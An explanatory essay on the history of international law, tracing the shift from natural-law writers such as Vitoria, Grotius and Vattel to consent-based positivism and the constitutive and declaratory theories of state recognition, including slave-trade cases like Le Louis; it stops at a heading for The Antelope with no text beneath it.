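# From natural law to positivism and constitutive recognition in nineteenth-century international law

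## What do natural law, positivism and recognition mean in international law?

International law is the set of rules for how states deal with one another, including when they may fight, how they acquire territory and what their treaties oblige them to do. Before the nineteenth century most writers called it the law of nations, a name that also covered rules they thought common to all mankind. The English phrase "international law" comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*.

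Between the sixteenth century and the First World War, leading jurists changed their account of where international law comes from and who has rights under it. Bartelson (2016), in *Recognition*, quotes writers from before and after this change. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, lecturing in 1539, argued that the American Indians owned their possessions because their cities, magistrates, laws and commerce showed the use of reason. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the German jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote that a state becomes a subject of international law only through recognition. Describing this change requires a few technical terms, some of which lawyers have used in more than one sense.

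### Natural law, positive law and positivism

Natural law consists of rules that bind everyone through reason or human nature, whether or not anyone has agreed to them. The idea goes back to Greek and Roman philosophers, among them Cicero and the Stoics, who thought that human reason could discover a moral order above the customs of particular societies. Medieval writers placed this idea within Christian theology. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made it less dependent on theology by insisting that his system would hold even if one assumed that God did not exist. In dealings between nations, natural rules apply even without a treaty. If killing envoys is contrary to reason, for example, the rule against it binds even a king who has signed no agreement.

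Positive law exists because someone made it or agreed to it. Statutes and treaties are clear examples. Custom is a harder case because states create it without an explicit agreement, by behaving in a regular way and accepting the practice as law. A jurist who wants to base all international law on agreement has to say that states consent to custom tacitly, by going along with it.

Positivism here means the view that international law consists only of rules that states have accepted, expressly or tacitly. Its best-known judicial statement came late, in the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 decision in the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. *Classical Legal Positivism in International Law Revisited* (Collins, 2013) quotes the court's premise that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". The court concluded that one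 may not presume restrictions on a state's independence. In effect, anyone who says that a state may not do something has the burden of proving that the state accepted a rule against it.

In *The Elements of International Legal Positivism*, Hovell (2022) sets out what she calls the classic view in three claims. One is that law is linked to the will of states. Another is that law arises only through recognised formal sources, chiefly treaty and custom. The third is that natural reason, moral principle and political ideology are excluded from legal argument to keep it objective. Someone who accepts the third claim can still find Vitoria's argument persuasive, but not as an argument about what the law is.

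Two other doctrines are also called positivism and are easy to confuse with this one. The older is that of the English jurist John Austin, who held in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) that every positive law is a command from a sovereign to people in a state of subjection. He defined a command as a wish that one party expresses to another, with the power and the purpose to inflict some evil if the other does not comply. Sovereign states have no common superior, so nobody can command them. Austin concluded that much of what people call international law consists of rules "set and enforced by mere opinion", and he classed it as "positive morality", alongside the law of honour and the law of fashion. The German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens had called his subject "positive international law", and Austin commented that "positive international morality" would have been exactly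 right.

So Austin's theory, strictly applied, leaves positivist international lawyers with no law to study. They needed a kind of law that did not require a superior, and they looked for it in agreement among equals. Hovell explains that Oppenheim made the existence of a community, rather than a sovereign, the first condition of law. Oppenheim found that community in the "Family of Nations", the circle of states among which nineteenth-century jurists thought international law applied.

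The other doctrine, which philosophers now call legal positivism, holds that what the law is depends on social facts and not on the law's merits. Austin held this too, which adds to the confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, the doctrine is compatible even with belief in a universal, objective morality grounded in human nature. A person can think that every people has a moral right to govern itself and still recognize that the law of 1900 gave many peoples no such right. Legal positivism also doesn't require that law rest on consent. H.L.A. Hart, perhaps its most influential defender, suspected that the idea of all international obligation as self-imposed came from "too much abstract dogma and too little respect for the facts". He pointed out that existing custom binds newly independent states, which never had a chance to agree to it. A person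 can therefore accept legal positivism and reject nineteenth-century positivism about international law.

### Sovereignty, legal personality and recognition

Sovereignty is ultimate authority over a territory and its people. It differs from power, since a state may have the final say over mining in its territory and still be much weaker than the company that owns the mine. Bartelson reports that in 1836 the American jurist Henry Wheaton divided sovereignty into internal and external. In Wheaton's account, a state's internal sovereignty, over its own people, needs nobody's approval, while its external sovereignty, towards other states, may need their recognition to be complete.

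Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under a legal order. Whatever has it is a subject of that order, while an object is something that the rights and duties of others concern. A ship, for example, is an object, so a thief who takes it wrongs the owner, not the ship. Many jurists around 1900 classed individual human beings as objects of international law, together with territory and the open sea. On their view, a state that mistreated a foreigner wronged the foreigner's own state, and the claim belonged to that state even if the law protected the foreigner well in practice.

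Recognition of a state is the act by which an existing state accepts another community as a state in law. Recognition of a government is a different act, though diplomats long handled the two together. The state is the legal person and the government represents it, so when a coup replaces the government, the state continues. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, illustrates the difference with the *Tinoco* arbitration. Tinoco's revolutionary regime had governed Costa Rica for thirty months without British recognition, and Britain later brought claims under concessions the regime had granted. Costa Rica's statehood was not at issue, and the arbitrator, William Howard Taft, treated non-recognition as evidence about whether the regime had really been in control. That evidence was weaker where foreign governments had withheld recognition because they disliked how the regime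 came to power, and it could not outweigh the proof that Tinoco had governed.

About the recognition of states there are two main theories. According to the constitutive theory, recognition creates a state's international legal personality. According to the declaratory theory, a state has legal personality once it exists in fact, and recognition only acknowledges this. (To exist in fact, by the usual modern criteria, a community must be independent, must have a permanent population and a defined territory, and must have an effective government that is able to deal with other states.)

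### The case of states A, B and C

Suppose a coastal province breaks away from an empire, drives out the imperial army and governs itself as state C. The empire has given up trying to retake it. State A recognises C and sends an ambassador, but state B does not recognise it. B's navy then seizes several of C's ships on the high seas and keeps them, with no grounds that would justify seizing a recognised state's ships.

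Under the declaratory theory, B has wronged C. C was already a legal person when A's ambassador arrived, so B owed it the basic duties that states owe one another, and B's refusal to recognise C is no defence. C can demand its ships back as a matter of right.

Under the constitutive theory, at least in its pure form, C is a legal person for A but not for B. C therefore has a right that A leave its ships alone, but B owes it no such duty, even if what B did may be greedy or reckless. If merchants from A had cargo aboard, A can complain about the cargo. C's own loss counts in law only so far as it is also a loss to a state that B recognises. The two theories disagree about whether C has standing of its own, meaning claims that the legal order must take into account, or only the standing that existing members choose to give it.

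Under the constitutive theory, if C is not a legal person in relation to B, then C owes B nothing either and may seize B's ships in return without breaking any duty. States that withhold recognition seldom want this odd result. Crawford observes that certain Arab states have long held Israel accountable under humanitarian and human rights law while refusing to recognise it, and he takes such practice as support for the declaratory view.

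Recognition still has practical effects under the declaratory theory. B need not exchange ambassadors or make treaties with C, since those relations are optional. B's courts may also refuse to let C sue, as English and American courts ordinarily do with unrecognised states, so C could have a valid claim in international law that no court in B would hear. Crawford warns against reading such refusals as proof of the constitutive theory, because national courts often follow their own governments on these questions.

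The best argument for the constitutive theory comes from the twentieth-century jurist Hersch Lauterpacht. Whether a community has become a state can be a hard question of fact and law, and without an impartial international body to answer it, existing states must. The invented case leaves out this difficulty by stipulating that the empire has given up. If imperial troops were still fighting in C's hills, A and B might disagree in good faith about whether C was a state. But the need for existing states to decide the question doesn't seem to show that their decision creates the new state. A court may have to decide whether a missing sailor is alive, and its decision has consequences, but whether he is alive doesn't depend on it.

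Crawford also raises practical problems. He asks how many states must recognise C before it exists, whether it can exist for some states and not for others (Lauterpacht called this a "grotesque spectacle"), and whether B, having refused recognition, may annex C's territory. His objection of principle is that no state can, by its own independent judgement, remove a competence that international law has given to another. A determined constitutivist would reply that C has no such competence until it is recognised, so there is nothing to remove. The two sides then disagree about where international rights and duties come from, which Chen, in a book on recognition, called a "fundamental cleavage". One side traces them all to the state itself, while the other holds that a system of law above the state determines its rights and duties.

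### Four questions that come apart

It is tempting to sort the whole history into two camps, with natural lawyers who counted every people in and positivists who kept most of them out by refusing recognition. Bartelson disputes one part of this picture, the belief that recognition is the offspring of positivism. The picture as a whole runs together four questions:

- Source: does the law come from reason and nature, or from what states have accepted?
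- Reach: towards whom must one behave lawfully?
- Membership: who belongs to the circle of states that enjoys the whole of the law?
- Personality: does a community become a legal person by existing in fact, or by being recognised?

A writer can derive the law from treaties and customs without making legal personality depend on recognition, as Martens did. His 1789 treatise drew the law of modern Europe from those sources, and Bartelson calls him a proto-positivist. Yet Martens held that foreign powers could treat a people as independent if it had declared its independence and was still maintaining it. He added that once a nation had acknowledged the independence of a state in revolt, foreign powers did not need to acknowledge it.

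The Scottish jurist James Lorimer remained attached to natural law in the 1880s, when it was losing ground, but he did not extend full recognition to all peoples. He divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, with full recognition for the first, partial recognition for the second and "merely human" recognition for the third.

The reach of international law is also distinct from membership in international society. In his 1758 treatise, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that any nation that really governed itself belonged to the natural society of nations. He also described modern Europe as "a kind of republic", a much smaller group held together by resident ministers and perpetual negotiation. In 1894 the English jurist John Westlake wrote that international society could admit outside states to parts of its law without admitting them to the whole, so an outsider might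 have some legal rights without being a member. In 1820 the philosopher G.W.F. Hegel made recognition essential to statehood but did not suppose that it created any larger society.

The questions are related. If law is agreement, somebody has to say who the parties are, so a positivist needs a test of membership more urgently than a natural lawyer does. But the need for a test does not settle which test to use. States could accept, as a rule of custom, that any community becomes a legal person as soon as it is independent in fact. Such a rule would have an entirely positive source, and under it C would have its claim against B on the day of the seizure.

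### Timeline

- 1539: Francisco de Vitoria lectures on the American Indians
- 1598: Alberico Gentili, *De Jure Belli*
- 1625: Hugo Grotius, *De Jure Belli ac Pacis*
- 1650: Richard Zouche's treatise on the law between nations
- 1758: Emer de Vattel, *Le Droit des gens*
- 1776: American Declaration of Independence
- 1789: Georg Friedrich von Martens, *Précis du droit des gens moderne de l'Europe*
- 1820: G.W.F. Hegel, *Philosophy of Right*
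- 1832: John Austin, *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*
- 1836: Henry Wheaton, *Elements of International Law*
- 1883: James Lorimer, *The Institutes of the Law of Nations*, first volume
- 1894: John Westlake, *Chapters on the Principles of International Law*
- 1905: Lassa Oppenheim, *International Law*, first volume
- 1927: *Lotus* judgment
- 1933: Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States

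## What standing did natural-law writers give to peoples outside Christian Europe?

Spain had held power over some of the American Indians for about forty years when Vitoria lectured on them in 1539. He was a Dominican friar who taught theology at Salamanca, and Vitoria, in *The First Relectio*, explains why he thought Spain's right to be there was still an open question. Well-informed and upright men had run the whole enterprise, so one might suppose that they had run it justly. But he kept hearing of massacres, of innocent people robbed and of princes driven from their lands. He also thought that lawyers could not settle the matter by themselves. The Indians had not been subject to European human law, so the answer had to come from divine law, which was a theologian's business. (In practice he argues from scripture, Roman law and natural reason all at once.)

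### Who can own land?

The Indians held their lands in peace before the Spanish arrived, both as private owners and as rulers. Vitoria thought this was enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to dispossess them. He could think of only a few possible grounds for doing so: that the Indians were sinners or unbelievers, or that they lacked reason.

Vitoria argued that sin does not take away people's right to own property, because ownership does not depend on God's favour. The English theologian John Wycliffe had taught that nobody in mortal sin could own anything, but the Council of Constance had condemned the doctrine. Unbelief does not take away the right either. Christians already accepted that Muslims and Jews owned their property, and Vitoria thought it would be harsh to give worse treatment to people who had never harmed Christians.

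On reason, Vitoria starts from the premise that ownership is a right and that only a creature that can be wronged can have rights. Keeping a wolf from its prey does not wrong it, so wolves own nothing. A child too young to reason can be wronged, and can inherit property that its guardian does not own. Vitoria is inclined to say the same of the permanently insane, though he leaves their civil ownership to the jurists. By this standard the Indians would be owners even if they were as stupid as some Spaniards alleged. Vitoria does not think they are. He blames their apparent dullness mostly on upbringing, and adds that many peasants in Spain seem little better than animals.

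Having argued that the Indians own their lands, Vitoria rejects most of the usual justifications for conquest. The emperor is not lord of the world, and even if he were, his jurisdiction would not entitle him to take its provinces for himself. The pope has no worldly power over people outside the Church, so he could not give their lands to Spain, and they did no wrong by ignoring him. Discovery gives title only to things without an owner. By itself, Vitoria says, it supports the Spanish seizure no more than if the Indians had discovered Spain. Rejecting Christianity is no ground for war either, since belief is an act of the will and war can only make people pretend to believe. Christian princes also have no jurisdiction over the Indians, so they may not punish them for sins against natural law.

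Some Spaniards also claimed that the Indians had freely accepted the king of Spain as their lord. Vitoria replied that fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and that both had strongly influenced this one. The Indians may not have understood what they were being asked, and the Spaniards asking them had come armed. He added that the people could not replace their princes without good reason, and that the princes could not appoint a new ruler without the people's consent.

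According to Vitoria, the Indians had property, lawful rulers and immunity from foreign punishment before any European knew they existed, so none of this depended on recognition.

### Guests who could go to war

Vitoria then listed titles by which Spain could have acquired power lawfully, starting with what he called natural society and fellowship. He argued that anyone could travel anywhere when the world began and people held everything in common, and that people did not mean to end that freedom when they divided up the land. The French could not lawfully keep harmless Spaniards out of France, so the Indians could not lawfully keep them out of America. The Spaniards could also trade there, bringing goods that the Indians lacked and taking away gold, and native princes could not forbid it. Where other foreigners were free to dig for gold or fish for pearls, Spaniards were too.

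He also argued that, even if some of this did not follow from nature, a decision by most of mankind that nobody should drive strangers out would have the force of law, despite the objections of the rest. So even in his account, people make some law by agreement, and it binds those who never agreed to it.

Vitoria argues that if the Indians refuse to let the Spaniards in, the Spaniards must begin with persuasion. If the Indians then use force, the Spaniards may defend themselves and build forts. But he concedes that people who see strangely dressed, armed and much more powerful men arrive may reasonably be afraid. If they attack out of fear, the Spaniards may only protect themselves, with as little damage as possible. The war is then just on both sides, because the Spaniards are in the right and the Indians could not have known better. If the Spaniards do everything they can to show that they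 mean no harm and the Indians still try to destroy them, the Spaniards may treat them as enemies in the full sense, since a prince fighting a just war becomes the judge of his enemies. They may then seize the Indians' goods, take them captive and replace their rulers.

Several other titles could lead to the same result. Spaniards could fight for the freedom to preach, though not to compel belief. They could protect converts from rulers who tried to force them back to idolatry, and help an ally, as they were said to have helped the Tlaxcaltecs against the Mexicans. They could also stop human sacrifice, even if all the Indians approved of it, because nobody had the right to hand himself or his children over to be killed.

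Vitoria was uneasy about a last title, guardianship, and would neither affirm nor wholly condemn it. If the Indians really could not govern themselves, Spain might govern them for their own good, as one would govern orphans. Here he reports that they had no proper laws or magistrates and no craftsmen, although earlier in the same lecture he had offered their laws, magistrates and workshops as proof that they could reason.

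The right of hospitality was reciprocal on paper, but the Indians were in no position to exercise it in Spain. Still, Vitoria's lecture described how Spain *could* have acquired a lawful title, rather than licensing conquest outright. The Spaniards had to do no harm and not go looking for pretexts, and Vitoria said he feared that they had gone beyond what the law allowed. He did not try to establish the facts needed to judge whether the actual conquest met his conditions.

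### Grotius on title, trade and punishment

Seventy years later Grotius used many of the same arguments on behalf of a trading company. In February 1603 a Dutch captain seized a Portuguese ship, the *Santa Catarina*, in the Straits of Singapore. Its cargo fetched more than three million guilders in Amsterdam, nearly a year's revenue for the English government. The Dutch East India Company asked Grotius, then twenty-one, for a legal defence of the seizure. He published part of what he wrote as *The Free Sea* (1609), again at the company's urging, according to its modern editor, David Armitage.

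The Portuguese wanted to keep the Dutch out of the East Indies, so Grotius set out to show that the East Indies did not belong to Portugal. He argued that Java and most of the Moluccas had always had their own kings and laws, and that the Portuguese paid tribute and asked permission to trade there, which owners would not have to do. He denied that the Portuguese had discovered India, since Horace had already mentioned it in a poem. The pope's division of the world, he argued, might settle a quarrel between Spain and Portugal but did not affect anyone else. Following Thomas Aquinas and Vitoria, Grotius held that taking people's goods because they are unbelievers is robbery, just as it is to take them from Christians. He also rejected the excuse that conquest would civilise the conquered, citing Plutarch's view that this was a cover for greed.

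Grotius's client, the Dutch East India Company, benefited if Asian rulers had valid title, because Portugal could not close Java to the Dutch if Java belonged to the Javanese. But the company also needed a right to trade there. In his first chapter, Grotius declared it a clear and unchangeable rule that any nation may go to any other and trade with it, and he cited Vitoria to show that refusing trade could be a just cause of war. He added that even if the Portuguese had been lords of those countries, they would have done wrong to shut the Dutch out. The same reasoning seems to apply to a Javanese king who did not want to trade. Grotius also concluded that merchants could resist interference without waiting for any public authority, so the company could do some of the enforcing itself.

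Grotius's main treatise, *The Law of War and Peace* (1625), also gave non-Christian rulers standing as treaty partners. He held that natural law gives everyone the right to make treaties, regardless of religion, so a Christian prince must keep his promises to a Muslim or pagan one. On this view, the other ruler is already a legal person before the treaty is made and does not become one through it.

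Grotius's most dangerous doctrine for peoples outside Christian Europe appears in the same book, in the chapter *On Punishments*. He argues that natural law itself allows people to punish wrongdoers. Before there were states, any individual who was not guilty of a similar crime could do so. When states formed, their rulers took over this power, and because no earthly court stood above them, they could use it beyond their own borders. Sovereigns may therefore punish injuries to themselves and their subjects, as well as gross violations of the law of nature against other states and their subjects. His examples of offenders include cannibals and pirates.

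Vitoria had held that only someone with jurisdiction could punish. Grotius disagreed with him by name, arguing that the power to punish came from nature and existed before any jurisdiction. But he warned that people mistake their own customs for natural law, and that wars of punishment are suspect unless the crimes are very serious and very clear.

Grotius thought that the principles of natural law were almost as evident as things we see with our eyes, and he took agreement among writers of different times and places as further evidence for them. These writers were philosophers, historians, poets and orators, and a large share of those he cites were Greeks and Romans. To support the claim that even the uneducated know what is just, he mentions a chorus of barbarian women in a play, but the Greek playwright Euripides wrote their lines.

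### Pufendorf and Wolff on who makes the law

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought Vitoria had been much too generous to travellers. In his treatise of 1672, he argued that a natural bond among human beings does not stop an owner from deciding whether to share what he owns. He thought it absurd to give foreigners an unlimited right to come and live in a country without asking how many they are, what they want and whether they mean to stay. A host has a duty of humanity to be kind to harmless strangers, but failing in it does not by itself give them a reason for war. This argument undercut the Spaniards' strongest legal justification for conquest in the Americas.

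In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), Pufendorf agreed with Thomas Hobbes that the law of nations is the law of nature applied to states. He denied that there was a separate positive law of nations with legal force, because law in the strict sense comes from a superior and sovereign states have no human superior. He still counted natural law as genuine law, so he avoided Austin's later conclusion that international law is only morality. In Pufendorf's view, when many countries have the same rules about contracts, their legislators have merely happened to agree. He held that treaties create obligations but are no more a part of law in general than private bargains are a part of a kingdom's civil law.

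If all real law between states comes from nature, outsiders have one protection, because no group of European princes can make a law for itself and then claim that the rest of the world is outside the law. An ambassador from a distant kingdom is inviolable whether or not his king has signed anything, since natural law requires everyone to seek peace and nobody can make peace without envoys.

The doctrine offers these peoples less in war. European armies had customs that softened the fighting, such as rules on whom to spare and how to treat captives. Pufendorf regarded these as a sort of etiquette. In his view, someone fighting a just war may ignore them and follow natural law alone, and is guilty only of clumsiness, like a gladiator who wounds his opponent in a way his art forbids. He may still find it prudent to keep the customs so that the enemy will be gentler in return, but a people that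 could not retaliate in kind would get little protection from customs kept for that reason.

Christian Wolff, a philosopher at Halle, wanted the law of nations to be a science of its own. He argued that states, like individuals in a state of nature, are born free and are bound by natural law. But because a state differs in kind from an individual, he thought natural law had to change somewhat when applied to states. To explain the changes, he imagined a great republic, set up by nature, to which all the nations of the world belong. He called the civil law of this republic the voluntary law of nations.

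No people has to apply for membership in Wolff's imaginary republic of nations. This is nearly the opposite of the later idea of a family of nations whose members decide whom to admit. But because the republic is imaginary, its members cannot vote, and someone has to work out what they would agree to if they reasoned properly. Near the beginning of his treatise on the law of nations, Wolff looks to what the more civilised nations have approved. A people could therefore be a full member by nature while others decided what it was presumed to want.

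### Vattel's equal nations

Vattel rejected the idea that nations form a great republic. In a civil society, he wrote, each member gives up some of his rights to the whole, and an authority can command everyone. States have neither given up rights in this way nor accepted such an authority. They also need one another less than individuals do, since a nation can supply most of its own wants, and they need independence to govern themselves well. The only society among nations is the one nature has established among all human beings.

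In that society all states are equal. Men are naturally equal, nations consist of men, and so nations inherit the same rights and obligations. Strength makes no difference. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", Vattel says, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. He divides the law that governs them into four parts:

- The necessary law is natural law as it applies to states. It binds every nation in conscience, and no treaty can alter it.
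- The voluntary law consists of rules that nations have to accept in their dealings because each is free and none may judge another. Vattel presumes that they have all consented to it.
- The conventional law comes from treaties and binds only the parties.
- The customary law rests on tacit consent and binds only the nations that have adopted the custom.

He groups the last three together as positive law, since they come from the will of nations, real or presumed.

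Vattel also distinguishes perfect rights, which the holder may enforce by force, from imperfect rights, which only allow the holder to ask. Where a nation is entitled to judge for itself what its duty requires, other nations' rights against it are imperfect. For example, nations ought to trade with one another, but each decides whether it can do so without harming itself, so a merchant at a closed port can ask to trade but has to accept a refusal. Jennifer Pitts, in *Boundaries of the International*, notes that Vattel thought China had acted justly when it barred foreigners. On this view, Vitoria's guests would have no right to go to war over a refusal.

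Vattel also criticised Grotius for letting states punish breaches of natural law that did not affect their own rights or safety. Pitts reports that he called the Europeans who had attacked the American nations usurpers, and thought their pretext of civilising and converting those nations unjust and ridiculous.

But Vattel allowed all nations to use force against one that openly trampled on the laws of natural society. He had in mind peoples whose customs and government encouraged piracy or the abuse of foreigners. The rule applies to any nation in principle, but Pitts finds that Vattel tends to single out Muslim states in his examples and says much less about the violence of European expansion.

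The voluntary law could also hurt the weak. A powerful state that invades a small neighbour over an invented grievance is guilty of a crime under the necessary law. But both states claim to be in the right, and no other nation may give a final judgment, so outwardly they have the same rights. The small state's equality doesn't ensure that anyone will defend it. Vattel thought that nations often had to put up with injustice because trying to correct it would destroy their independence.

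### Land that a people does not cultivate

Vattel also attached a condition about land to the equality of nations. In Book I of *The Law of Nations*, he treated cultivation as a duty that nature imposes on every nation, because the earth could not otherwise feed its population. He argued that peoples who live by hunting or herding take up more land than they would need if they farmed, so they have no reason to complain if more industrious nations, short of space, settle on part of it. He called the conquest of Mexico and Peru a usurpation because those were civilised empires. Colonies in North America could be quite lawful if they kept within just bounds, because in his view the inhabitants had roamed over the land without really possessing it. He still praised William Penn and the New England Puritans for buying their land from the Indians.

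Vattel's view that foreigners may enforce the duty to farm seems hard to reconcile with his principle that each nation judges how to perform its own duties. His best reply is that the hunters never had a true title to the whole territory, so the settlers are taking only what was left over, not enforcing a duty. The argument then depends on what counts as possession. Armitage traces an earlier version of it to Grotius, who derived ownership from physically taking hold of a thing and using it. Vitoria had asked only whether the Indians could suffer a wrong and whether they had been living on their land in peace. A people that had hunted in a forest for centuries could apparently pass Vitoria's test and fail Vattel's only if Vattel's already assumes that real use means European use.

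The argument was also factually weak, since many of the peoples colonists displaced in eastern North America grew maize. British politicians nevertheless regularly cited Vattel in the 1840s to support settlement in New Zealand, according to Pitts. In 1845 Lord John Russell told the House of Commons that it must either treat the country as the home of a civilised people or apply Vattel's principle, which he took to mean that "savages" could hold only the land they occupied.

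### Did Vattel's law cover the globe?

Historians disagree about whom Vattel was writing for. C.H. Alexandrowicz, who studied European treaties with Asian rulers, read him as the last in a line of universalists going back to the Spanish theologians. On his reading, non-European states had full legal status in Vattel's system even before anyone recognised them. Ian Hunter thinks Vattel's universal language is misleading. He argues that Vattel took the Protestant farming and military republic he knew from Switzerland as the model for every nation.

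Vattel's text supports both a universal and a European reading of his law of nations. He constantly writes about mankind and the universal society of nations, and he complains in his preface that other authors reduce the law of nations to the customs that some nations have accepted. He holds that a difference of religion does not excuse a nation from its duties of humanity towards another. But most of his examples come from modern Europe, and when he mentions that a company of Dutch merchants possesses whole kingdoms in the East, he doesn't ask whether it holds them lawfully.

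Readers soon used Vattel's book in both ways. In 1794, while prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, before the House of Lords, Edmund Burke declared that the law of nations was the law of India as well as of Europe. He relied on Vattel to defend Chait Singh, a dependent ruler whom Hastings had deposed. Five years later the English judge Sir William Scott cited Vattel as evidence of the practice of modern Europe.

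Pitts takes a position between Alexandrowicz and Hunter. She thinks Vattel's universalism is sincere but that his treatment of non-European examples puts those peoples' legal standing in doubt. She also points out that Alexandrowicz relies on Burke's use of Vattel in the Indian case, since Vattel's own examples of dependent rulers were all European. This seems right, because although Vattel's principles do cover Benares, it was Burke who applied them there. Pitts adds that Vattel's account of the world had no proper place for empires. He treated every state as a single moral person with its own territory, which made it hard to see that some states ruled others.

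### Standing without protection

A people outside Europe could therefore have substantial legal rights without anyone granting them. For most of these writers, though, the final remedy for a serious wrong was war, and there was no court to decide who had been wronged. If Spaniards and Indians disagreed about whether the Spaniards had behaved as peaceful guests, each side had to judge for itself, and the Spaniards were better able to enforce their judgment because they had the stronger army.

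At the end of his lecture, Vitoria considered the objection that if none of the lawful titles applied, Spain would have to leave America, at great cost to the royal treasury. He answered that trade could continue without conquest, as the Portuguese had shown elsewhere, and that the king could fairly tax the gold and silver at a fifth or more. He added that there were now so many converts that it would be neither prudent nor lawful for the king to stop governing the country altogether. So even if Spain had taken these peoples' lands without any right, they would remain under Spanish administration to some extent.

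Later admirers could praise such a defence of the Indians without feeling bound by it. *Defending Empire*, a study of the Salamanca theologians, quotes the English lawyer Sir Travers Twiss praising Vitoria's courage in vindicating "the right of the oppressed". Twiss was also paid to champion King Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

Pitts describes how Algerian and Chinese statesmen sought out translations of passages from Vattel in the 1830s and 1840s to use in disputes with France and Britain. The Chinese wanted to stop the opium trade, and Vattel held that a state may refuse foreign commerce. By then, people in England were quoting Vattel as a joke. A popular comic verse told of a French consul in Algiers who, threatened with execution, recited Grotius and Pufendorf and proved from Vattel that killing him would be "quite atrocious". Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, quoted the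 verse in the House of Commons in July 1840, in a debate about going to war with China.

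## How did consent replace nature as the basis of the law of nations?

By 1840, when Palmerston quoted comic verse about Vattel in Parliament, lawyers had spent some sixty years collecting treaties and records of what governments had done, and looking there for the rules of the law of nations. Most of them still believed in natural law, but they relied on it less and less when they had to say what a particular government could lawfully do.

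### Reading the law out of treaties

Johann Jakob Moser, a jurist from Württemberg, took this method further than almost anyone. His ten-volume essay on the newest European law of nations (1777–1780) draws mainly on what European powers had done since 1740. Moser wanted to report how sovereigns behaved rather than tell them what justice required, and when they disagreed about a rule, he reported the disagreement.

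Practical lawyers had good reasons to want the law based on consent. For example, if a neutral merchant ship carried enemy goods in wartime, one could argue from nature that a belligerent could seize the goods because they belonged to an enemy, or that it had to let them pass because the ship belonged to a friend. Established usage allowed the seizure, but many treaties protected such goods under the rule that "free ships make free goods". To know whether his cargo was safe, a merchant had to find out which treaties the governments involved had signed.

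Georg Friedrich von Martens, who taught at Göttingen, turned the method into a handbook in 1789 and began publishing a large collection of treaties two years later. Each treaty bound only a few parties, so he derived a general law by comparing them. If most European powers had made similar treaties on a subject, or followed similar customs, a scholar could state the common rule and call it the positive law of nations of modern Europe. Vattel had presumed that nations consented to his voluntary law, but Martens wanted documentary evidence of their consent.

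Martens's comparison of treaties doesn't quite establish an obligation. A government that has not signed can always reply, as Pufendorf argued, that treaties are only private bargains. The evidence is also ambiguous, since twenty treaties with the same clause may show that governments regard the clause as law, or that they had to write it down because the law was otherwise. Martens also relied on natural law for questions that treaties and customs left open, so natural law still supported his positive law.

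### One law of nations or several?

Martens wrote about Europe because his documents were European. Robert Ward, an English barrister, argued in 1795 that a law of nations could belong only to a particular group of peoples. He accepted that there might be a law of nature, but pointed out that peoples who had thought hard about right and wrong still disagreed about what it required, for instance about whether a victor could kill or enslave his prisoners. Ward concluded that reason alone could not give everyone the same duties. He thought a people got its firm moral rules from its religion and institutions, and since these differed, the world contained several laws of nations, each for its own "set" or "class" of nations.

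On this view, a European could not fairly accuse a distant ruler of breaking European rules about prisoners, and the ruler could not claim the benefit of those rules.

Ward's argument relies little on consent. He thought Europe's law owed its authority largely to Christianity, and he traced its growth to medieval institutions such as feudalism, chivalry and a common church. The New York jurist James Kent borrowed this history for *Of the Foundation and History of the Law of Nations*, the first of his lectures on American law, which he published in 1826. Kent considered the positive part of the law of nations, founded on "usage, consent, and agreement", the most useful. But he refused to separate it from natural law because he thought doing so would encourage governments to believe they owed less justice to foreigners than to their own people.

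Kent divided the law of nations into two layers. The natural layer bound all mankind in every age. To this, the Christian nations of Europe and their descendants in America had added a law "peculiar to themselves". A lawyer could accept both without difficulty until they conflicted, as they did over the slave trade, which European governments had permitted for centuries but many educated people had come to think contrary to nature.

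### *Le Louis*

In January 1816 a French ship, *Le Louis*, left Martinique for the coast of Africa. In March a British cutter tried to search her off Cape Mesurado, in what is now Liberia. According to the prosecution's version in the High Court of Admiralty's report of *Le Louis* (1817), the French crew resisted, killing eight of the cutter's men and wounding twelve. The French crew had bargained for twelve slaves but had not yet taken them on board. A British court at Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and the case went to London on appeal.

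The King's lawyers had a useful precedent in *The Amedie* (1810). Sir William Grant had held that, now that Britain had declared the slave trade unjust and unlawful, nobody could claim human beings as property "upon principles of universal law". He therefore presumed, on grounds of justice, that a slaver's owner had no right to the captives unless the owner could show that his own country's positive law gave him one. The American owner in that case lost because American law gave him no such right.

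Sir William Scott decided *Le Louis* the other way. He held that in peacetime no nation may stop and search another's ships unless they are pirates, and that a slaver is not a pirate, because pirates attack the ships of every country. He also held that the slave trade was not a crime under the law of nations. A court had to find the legal standard in long and general practice, treaties and the formal acts of civilized states, and these did not condemn the trade. France had refused to give Britain a right of search by treaty, and Scott found no proof that it had yet forbidden its subjects to trade in slaves. He ordered the ship's return.

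Scott asked his listeners not to take him for an apologist for the slave trade. The research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies calls him an avowed abolitionist and quotes him as saying that he must consider the trade not according to "any private moral apprehensions of my own" but "as the law considers ...".

A serious argument supports his position. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and if a good cause had entitled it to stop foreign ships in peacetime, Britain would also have decided which causes were good. Americans had particular reason to worry about this. *International Norms and Politics in the Marshall Court's Slave Trade Cases*, a legal history in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that the British navy had used its wartime right of search to take British-born sailors off American ships. President Monroe's government was determined not to concede such a right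 in peacetime, even against slavers. The rule that protected *Le Louis* also protected those sailors. According to Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, textbooks still cite the case for the freedom of navigation on the high seas.

In late 1821 Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, heard the case of *La Jeune Eugenie*, a slave ship flying the French flag that an American naval officer had captured. Story held that the slave trade broke the law of nations because it violated natural principles of justice, and he added that European governments had condemned it in their conferences and treaties. But he also wrote that a breach of the law of nations might sometimes be "a wrong without a remedy", and he handed the ship over to the king of France. The US government had let him know that it wanted to avoid a quarrel with the French.

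### *The Antelope*

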